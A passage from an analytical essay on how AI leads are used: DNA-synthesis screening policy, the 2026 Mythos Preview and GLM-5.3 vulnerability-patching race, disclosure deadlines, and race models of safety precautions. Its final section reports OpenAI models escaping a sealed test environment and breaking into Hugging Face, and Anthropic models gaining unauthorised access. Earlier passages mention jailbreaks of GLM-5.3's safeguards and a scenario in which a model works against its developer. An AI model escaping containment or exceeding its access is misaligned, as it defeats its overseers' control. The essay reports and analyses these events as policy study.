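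The detection rate also leaves out suppliers that don't screen. Mehta and Hopkins report that in 2024 the major companies commonly checked their orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% did, all with tools that caught 97% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would have about a 22% chance of getting through, nearly all of it because of the suppliers that don't screen. An attacker would not choose at random, so better software can't make up for suppliers that don't screen.

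### Developers' warnings and the government's response

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats (quoted in Toner). That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give such help. These warnings concerned general-purpose chatbots, which might supply expertise that an amateur lacks. They also covered infectious diseases, which can do far more damage than a toxin because they spread from person to person.

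Later evidence gave the warnings some support. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes controlled trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. Even with a better plan, they would still be far from having a weapon, because laboratory work is difficult and often fails.

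When OpenAI gave its warning, the United States already had a limited screening rule. A framework issued in April 2024 required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Its status became uncertain when President Trump withdrew the Biden executive order behind it. On 5 May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework and strengthen enforcement.

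According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The delay alone was longer than the Microsoft-led team took to repair the software. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, more than two and a half years after OpenAI's warning.

The new rules are stronger than the 2024 framework, which relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. NIST will now test screening tools and try to get dangerous orders past them. Suppliers that want federally funded customers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that an approved screening tool has not cleared. Researchers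 who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but thinks the minimum length leaves a gap, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new DNA-making machines, not the many already in laboratories. NIST also has to do a great deal of work quickly, and the government has not given it enough money for it.

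Only Congress can close the largest gap. The Senate bill, from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require all suppliers that sell to American customers to screen orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Major American suppliers have also backed legislation. Neither the Senate bill nor its House counterpart has become law, and both will lapse when the new Congress takes over in January 2027.

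| Place | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal funding condition | Issued in November 2026, full effect October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Introduced January 2026, not passed |
| United States | House bill H.R. 10197 | Introduced August 2026, not passed |
| European Union | Mandatory screening by all sellers and makers | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
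| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Published October 2024, voluntary |
| New Zealand | Mandatory screening | Bill stalled |

In 2024 no country legally required suppliers to screen DNA orders, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024). Mehta and Hopkins list 18 American federal actions on screening between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Fourteen of the 18 were reports, letters, announcements and bills, and none of these required suppliers to screen orders.

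Governments have required even less of AI developers. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense notes that no federal rule makes them test a model for biological risk before releasing it.

### Vaccines, masks and early warning

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (July 2026) argued that a lead helps much less against biological threats than against hacking. A few weeks might be enough for companies to find and repair flaws in their own software. Vaccines, protective equipment and more resilient infrastructure take far longer, so a government that waits until a company has built a dangerous model will start too late.

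This makes patching software sound easier than it is. Many hospitals were slow to install the patch against WannaCry, and the DNA screening repair took ten months although it involved only a handful of companies. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins are right about the difference, as Covid-19 shows. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, only slightly longer than the screening repair took. But manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to inject them. Scientists also could not start on a vaccine for that virus until they knew what it was, and an attacker would not publish the genome in advance.

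Some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. A well-fitted respirator mask filters particles out of the air whichever virus they carry. Laboratories that routinely sequence samples from patients or sewage can notice an organism nobody has seen before. Governments can therefore buy several of the defences on Toner's list before any AI model becomes dangerous, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins themselves recommend stockpiling protective equipment. Most of the preparation would then be finished before the lead began, and governments would only have to distribute masks or respond to an alarm.

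The same equipment helps against natural pandemics, so the money would not be wasted if the warnings about AI proved exaggerated. For that reason Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, and regards DNA screening as only one measure among many. Protection would still be incomplete, because it depends on people wearing masks and officials acting on early detection. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a stress test to identify failures in existing disease monitoring.

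American spending since the warnings has been uneven. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced it was ending 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can redesign this kind of vaccine for a new virus within days, though testing it takes much longer. The department was also funding work on a universal flu vaccine made by an older method. According to Mehta and Hopkins, cuts to the department's staff and budget have stalled important work on biosecurity policy.

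Even a government that buys equipment early has to keep replacing it. The United States handed out most of its national stock of respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. Many hospital staff then had to reuse single-use masks.

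## Claude Mythos Preview and the repair of software in 2026

Someone has to find a software flaw before anyone can patch it, whereas a government can buy masks before it knows which virus is coming. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public on 7 April 2026, made finding flaws much faster. Selected defenders had it for less than five months before anyone could download a model with similar capabilities. Anthropic published running counts of the flaws it reported and the patches it knew about, which makes this lead easier to measure than any of the earlier ones.

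Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call Mythos Preview the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. They work for Anthropic, but AISI also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic says that by 22 May it and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

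Anthropic expected its lead to be short. It warned in April that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and in May it predicted that many companies would soon have comparable models. It kept Mythos Preview from the public because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

### A lead of less than five months

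On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company gave selected security partners access and withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

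Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 ended the defenders' head start. Blanco reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that, in a test of building browser exploits, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is too small to show that either model is better. If they were equally good and each attempt were independent, a gap of six or more would appear by chance more than half the time.

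GLM-5.3 was weaker at complete attacks, in which an intruder has to get past a series of obstacles. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 such attacks in simulation, and it finished three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading closed models.

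Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free rival. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but that rating does not support the comparison with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models.

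Defenders outside Anthropic had 143 days before every criminal could download a substitute for Claude Mythos Preview, from 7 April to 28 August, when Z.ai's two weeks ran out. Anthropic's own lead began earlier, because by May it had already been scanning software with the model for a few months. Some hostile states may have built or stolen a comparable model before August. OpenAI was close behind from the start, since AISI saw a similar jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April.

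AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which would have suggested a date between early August and early November. It matched each open model with the closed models that scored about the same, and counted the months between their releases. The test had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and AISI allowed five attempts at each task. On these tasks, Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, matched two closed models released four months earlier. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar at hacking to one of those two, Claude Opus 4.6.

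The longer figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so open models were catching up faster. GLM-5.2 also cost less to run, at about $46 per attempt compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

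AISI treats the result from the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it ran only a few of them. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that a model could succeed against a well-guarded company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be shorter. It cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 appears to have repeated that jump in one skill, building browser exploits, in under five months.

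### From finding a flaw to patching it

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Companies build much of their software from such code. When the model flags a possible flaw, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether someone has already fixed it, and writes a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers then have to write a patch, and everyone who uses the code has to install it.

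By 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws in these projects as high or critical severity. People had checked 1,752 of them, confirming 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked, and knew of patches for 75.

One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates, so that a fake bank website looked genuine. Anthropic's counts show how many flaws have been patched, but not how many devices have installed the patches.

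Later totals are hard to compare with these because Anthropic publishes both a dashboard of overall counts and a ledger of individual flaws and their status. The dashboard figures for May come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The August figures combine *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) with *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026), which dates the August records to the 26th. The November figures come from EconoTimes and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

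| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (serious only) | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (serious only) | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, in the dashboard | 97 | not available | 629 |
| Marked fixed, in the ledger | not available | 202 | 217 |

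The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled between May and November, from 6% (97 of 1,596) to 12% (629 of 5,087). The better-known May figure of 14% (75 of 530) is not comparable with November's because it covers only serious flaws, whereas the November count includes minor ones. The November figures date from the 2nd but look more recent in some reports, such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), which repeated them on the 30th.

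The August column is the closest to the end of the lead, and the ledger then listed about 9% of the reported flaws as fixed. The ledger omits many patches, but Anthropic knew of only 629 patches by November, so in August it can't have known of patches for more than about 27% of the reported flaws. The follow-through was lower than either figure, because many users would not yet have installed the patches and nobody had checked thousands of the possible flaws the model had found.

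### Volunteers and paid engineers

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its disclosure policy allowed them, some had patched flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason no longer holds. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it was still holding back details of serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier.

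Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and they were overloaded with poor bug reports from AI tools before Mythos Preview arrived. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had very little time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If one volunteer received reports of 12 such flaws at once and patched them one after another, the last patch would be ready after 24 weeks, but the lead lasted only about 20. A company with 12 free engineers could finish in two weeks. A better model could help the volunteer by writing good patches, but it would not help much if it only found more flaws.

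Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it and can send updates straight to users, most of whom don't have to do anything to get them. Mozilla therefore built the defence quickly, and users adopted it quickly.

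Other companies also moved fast when repairing their own code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, issued over five times its usual number of patches in one release. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Some of these may be minor settings problems, so the number can't be compared directly with the open-source totals.

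Public disclosures of software flaws also surged. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs* for the research group Epoch AI, found that large and well-known organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. A company usually announces a flaw in its own product when it has a patch ready, so most of these disclosures probably came with repairs. Some of the disclosures would have happened without Glasswing, because other AI models were also finding flaws.

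Anthropic and its partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by May, but Anthropic has not said how many of them have patches or how many customers have installed those patches.

### VulnCheck's criticism

The security firm VulnCheck has tracked Glasswing since April and thinks that Anthropic oversold it. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, points out that the ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed on 2 November, against 37,966 claimed findings from the model. Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since the previous snapshot but only 15 fixes.

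The ledger undercounts fixes. Anthropic's dashboard showed almost three times as many patches on the same day. VulnCheck itself had attributed 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed in the ledger. Measuring fixes against all 37,966 findings also makes the result look worse than it was, because people had checked only about one in six and maintainers had not heard of most.

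The ledger also leaves out the flaws that Glasswing partners repaired in their own products. A company that uses Mythos Preview to search its own code doesn't have to credit Anthropic for what it finds. VulnCheck's calculation that Anthropic's 442 entries make up only 0.5% of the flaws catalogued in 2026 may therefore understate the model's contribution. This is hard to test, since outsiders can't see most of the private work and Anthropic has an interest in describing it generously.

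VulnCheck has a stronger case on the quality of the reports. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends the model's unchecked findings to maintainers who sign up, and so shifts part of the checking from Anthropic to them. Anthropic said its own staff could not keep up, having reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Nineteen of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still awaiting a verdict.

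That record looks very different from Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings its reviewers checked were real. But curl is only one project, and programmers have searched it so thoroughly that it may have few real flaws left. EconoTimes explains that the 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. A finding can therefore count as correct without leading to a repair.

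Unchecked reports may also mean that the true share of flaws with patches is higher than 12%, because some of the flaws counted as unpatched may not be real. By October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, and these probably make up much of the 5,087 flaws it counted as reported in November.

Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number fits that view, but it would also be low if patches had reached users before attackers could exploit the flaws.

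### Defenders without access

Fifty partners could cover only a small part of the world's software. Anthropic later gave 150 more organisations access, as Poireault notes, but most people who maintain open-source code or run hospital networks still had to use weaker models. Commey had warned that withholding a model may delay these defenders more than it delays a well-funded attacker.

Exclusion probably harmed them less than it first seemed. Researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The security firm Aisle claimed in June that its own AI agents were beating the model in several tests. The claim had some support, since VulnCheck found that Aisle had discovered and repaired an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic agreed that models already on sale could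 find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Volunteers who had no time to deal with existing reports also had more urgent needs than a better search tool.

The same facts weaken the case for withholding Mythos Preview, because attackers could buy those models too. Mythos Preview's advantage was greatest in building exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders can often repair a flaw without a working exploit, although an exploit helps them prove the flaw is serious.

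The US government briefly cut off more people from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw them, and that Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Anyone who relied on the models for defence went without them for 19 days. On 16 June, while they were unavailable, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Cyber Security News' *China's New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* describes growing concern inside the US government that its controls were not working.

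The damage was limited. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which customers had been able to use since February, so it gave attackers nothing on the level of Mythos Preview. Defenders also had alternatives. In June OpenAI made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less likely to refuse requests.

Lawfare argued that month that governments should stop fighting "an unwinnable battle" to keep dangerous models from bad actors and focus on securing their own systems and those of companies. GLM-5.3's arrival in August supports the forecast that restrictions would fail. But that doesn't mean they were useless, because Mozilla and other well-staffed companies repaired many flaws while the restrictions lasted.

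### The attacks that followed

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public sign of change. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. Blanco found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3.

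The most alarming flaw of the year emerged two weeks later in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. It let an attacker take control of the computer running the site. Researchers found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The PHP Foundation announced that a patch would arrive on 21 October, and several sites, including 4chan, closed or stopped accepting posts until then. Amazon reported that attackers had been using the flaw since at least 17 October.

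The flaw was 14 years old and had remained unfixed through more than six months of Project Glasswing. Someone had noticed it in 2024, but nobody thought it important. The defenders had failed at the first of the three steps that a useful lead requires, recognising the danger, and then had only a few days for the other two.

During those days, staff at the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, took its site offline, used Claude to adapt the fix to their older versions of PHP and tested the result with simulated attacks. The site was back online within a day. Mowshowitz thinks the outcome could have been very bad without this kind of work, and compares the work to the repairs that prevented the Year 2000 bug from causing much harm.

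October also brought serious flaws in GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and share code, and a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the earlier claim but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence and expensive repairs, and that some people in AI safety had described the danger reasonably. Lambert still thinks that others exaggerated, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

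Lambert also points out that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computers of Firefox users who visited it, but a criminal would still have had to get victims to visit the site. The experiment shows that Mozilla's 271 repairs had not made Firefox safe from GLM-5.3.

The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that criminals are not using it. They can run it on their own computers, where no company can watch them, and investigators seldom know which tools an intruder used. The same uncertainty applies to the PHP attacks, which nobody has shown to involve GLM-5.3. A collapse of essential services, however, would have been obvious whichever model had caused it. The worst predictions had not come true two months after the release, but it is too early to rule out a steady rise in ordinary crime.

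### Shorter disclosure periods

The PHP flaw was also rediscovered. Dan Lorenc, whose company distributes ready-made copies of PHP, heard from one of the original researchers that something was coming. That night his team found the same flaw with a leading AI model and very little guidance. Knowing that there was something to find made the search easier. But attackers were using the flaw by the following day, and they had presumably received no such hint.

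Herr and colleagues, who have the best figures on rediscovery from before AI models did much of the searching, found that a second party reported 12.7% of serious flaws. In November, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, or 23%, were labelled as duplicates. This may not mean that rediscovery has doubled, since the August ledger had no such label and some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's model reported twice. VulnCheck takes the figure as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. It had already noticed in June that some patches were older than Anthropic's reports of the same flaws.

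Anthropic says that it too is seeing more rediscovery, and on 16 November it announced shorter deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw, and 45 days before publishing any other. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing the full technical details. Anthropic no longer believes the two assumptions behind the old periods: that patches are written at human speed and that a flaw will probably stay private for months.

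The argument depends on how often others find the same flaw. If the chance that somebody else finds it is 2% each month, the risk over 90 days is about 6%, and cutting the period to 30 days reduces it to 2%. That is a small gain for a lot of extra pressure on maintainers. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the same cut reduces the risk from 49% to 20%, so a patch that arrives two months sooner is much more valuable.

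However, the benefit comes entirely from the earlier patch. Suppose a volunteer can't finish a patch before day 60, whatever the deadline. If there is a 20% chance each month that someone else finds the flaw, the old rule leaves a 36% chance that they find it before the patch is ready. Under the new rule, Anthropic discloses the flaw publicly on day 30, which gives attackers a month to use it. A shorter deadline protects users only if most maintainers can work faster, and in November Anthropic knew of no patch for seven in eight of the flaws it had reported.

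To soften the effect, Anthropic will send a suggested patch with its reports where it can, and agree on a manageable pace before it sends many reports to one project. The deadlines do not apply to OSS Scanner's unchecked findings. Anthropic will also negotiate a separate timetable for flaws that can't be repaired quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. Many of the organisations that struggled to install the patch against WannaCry use equipment that is hard to repair quickly, so the extra time may go to the owners who most need to move faster.

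## Whether AI developers spend a lead on safety

Anthropic needed thousands of maintainers and users to repair the flaws it found, but a developer can do most of the safety work on its own model without outside help. It needs a lead over rival developers to have time for this work. A company that is six months ahead can in principle spend six months on safety and still finish first.

### The case for a margin

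Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly, so the most dangerous period might last only months. If the United States had a "healthy lead" over China, it could give up some of that lead during that period to allow more work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. A lead of only two months would leave no margin. He therefore wanted much tighter security at American laboratories, since theft could end the lead before anyone could use it.

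*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, depicts a developer choosing whether to spend its lead on safety. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its best model is working against it while a Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending, the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts the model down, returns to an older one and builds successors whose written reasoning people can follow. The US government gives OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power, which makes up for some of the lost time. *AI 2027* does not recommend this ending as a plan.

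In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sorted safety plans by how much time they assume. With a strong international agreement, developers might have about ten years for safety work. If the US government made a longer lead a priority, they might have one to three years. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months if it was willing to spend most of its lead on safety. If it was not, the plan would depend on a few dozen worried employees doing what they could while the company raced.

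The essay *Slowing AI* argues that extra time is more useful shortly before developers deploy a critical model than earlier. Researchers can then study the dangerous system itself, with better AI tools to help them. A developer that uses up its lead before then will not have this extra time.

### Whether more time would help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the strategy of racing ahead and using the lead to work on safety. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI do what its operators want. People would normally learn this by trial and error, but the first serious error could be fatal. Chernobyl's operators neglected the safety manuals for a reactor that physicists understood well, whereas AI engineers don't have a manual to follow. In this view,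 it makes no difference how careful the winner is or which country it comes from, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from a similar worry about slow progress but usually reaches the opposite conclusion. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who will keep dying of disease and old age while developers wait. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives them more expected years as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives 42 expected years.

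Once waiting is possible, the best length of pause depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. If progress is very fast, a short pause is enough. If it is very slow, waiting leads to more deaths and gains little, so the calculation favours an early launch. For many assumptions in between, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

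Under the calculation, never launching is the best choice if the starting risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares believe both, so they disagree with Bostrom partly about facts that research could settle. They may also disagree about values, because a calculation that included future generations would justify much longer delays.

### A model of the race

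A company that knows how to use extra time may still decide not to take it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a model to work out when this would happen. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The chance that the winner's AI works safely equals its level of precautions, and if the AI doesn't work safely, there is a disaster.

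Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose complete safety takes ten months of work, and each month reduces the risk by ten percentage points. The leader is three months ahead, everyone knows this, and hostility is 0.6, so each team values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.4. If the leader plans eight months of precautions, its rival can win by taking just under five. The rival would have almost a 50% chance of success, worth just under 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the rival races.

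If the leader plans five months instead, the rival has to cut its own precautions to less than two months to win. Winning that way is worth less than 0.2 to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the rival has no reason to race. The leader can take at most five months of precautions without giving the rival a reason to race, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster.

More generally, let Δ be the lead and *s* the leader's precautions, both as fractions of the time that complete safety takes. A rival can get almost *s* − Δ by overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) by holding back. It holds back if the first is no larger than the second, so the most the leader can afford is

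$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1. The leader can take more precautions than the length of its lead because its rival fears a disaster too. The table gives the resulting risk when complete safety takes ten months.

| Lead | Hostility 0.3 | Hostility 0.6 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 3 months | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Reducing hostility can therefore reduce the risk as much as lengthening the lead. With a three-month lead and hostility of 0.6, either halving hostility or doubling the lead removes the risk.

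A surprising result is that knowing more about rivals can make a disaster more likely. For two maximally hostile teams, each placed at random within a 20-month range of capability, the risk is zero if neither knows either team's position, because both take full precautions. The risk rises to 33% if each knows only its own position, and to 42% if both know both positions. Without this knowledge, a team gains little by skipping a month of precautions, since this changes the winner only if the teams are less than a month apart. If it can see a rival close behind, it knows it has to hurry to stay ahead.

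The model treats the race as a single event, but companies release a new AI model every few months and can correct some mistakes. It also assumes that precautions work, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It had held back GPT-2 to give other people time to prepare, but it used this delay mainly to work on the model itself. Its announcement said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and better aligned. More than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Accuracy also makes a product easier to sell, so some of this work would have been worth doing even without the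 safety benefits.

OpenAI was far ahead, although it could not have been sure of that. Google and Anthropic did not publicly release models that clearly competed with GPT-4 until February and March 2024, about a year after GPT-4 was released and 18 months after its training ended.

The delay probably used up little of that lead. A company that postpones a release gives up sales, but its researchers can keep developing the next model, so rivals catch up only if the company also slows its research. During the delay, in November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model, which set off a commercial race. Microsoft built an early version of GPT-4 into Bing five weeks before the official release, and the chatbot soon threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him.

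### Less testing and conditional promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for routine checks, but automation would not necessarily help testers find a danger nobody had thought of.

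OpenAI had also lost most of its lead. In January the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a model that reasoned about as well as one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. In March Google's newest model had taken first place in a popular ranking.

A long gap before a release does not always mean long testing. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. In February, Altman had said that o3 would come out only as part of GPT-5. He changed the plan in April, partly because the different systems were proving hard to combine and partly because he wanted to be sure of having enough computing capacity for GPT-5. These product and computing decisions apparently did not give o3's testers much more time.

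That month OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. A new clause allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, say publicly that it was making an exception, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the company could similarly lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection, but it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

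In February 2026, according to Time, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Under the new policy, it promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that once a rival has put a dangerous capability on the market, a careful company protects few people by holding back, and it may lose the money and influence it needs to do safety work. But the clauses make safeguards weakest when competition is closest. Two companies that are roughly level can each decide that the other is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach a dangerous result in practice, by each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

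### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed-off test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection.

OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used the time to isolate its training systems, extend its monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well, until it had set stricter security rules for them. It restarted the main run on 28 August.

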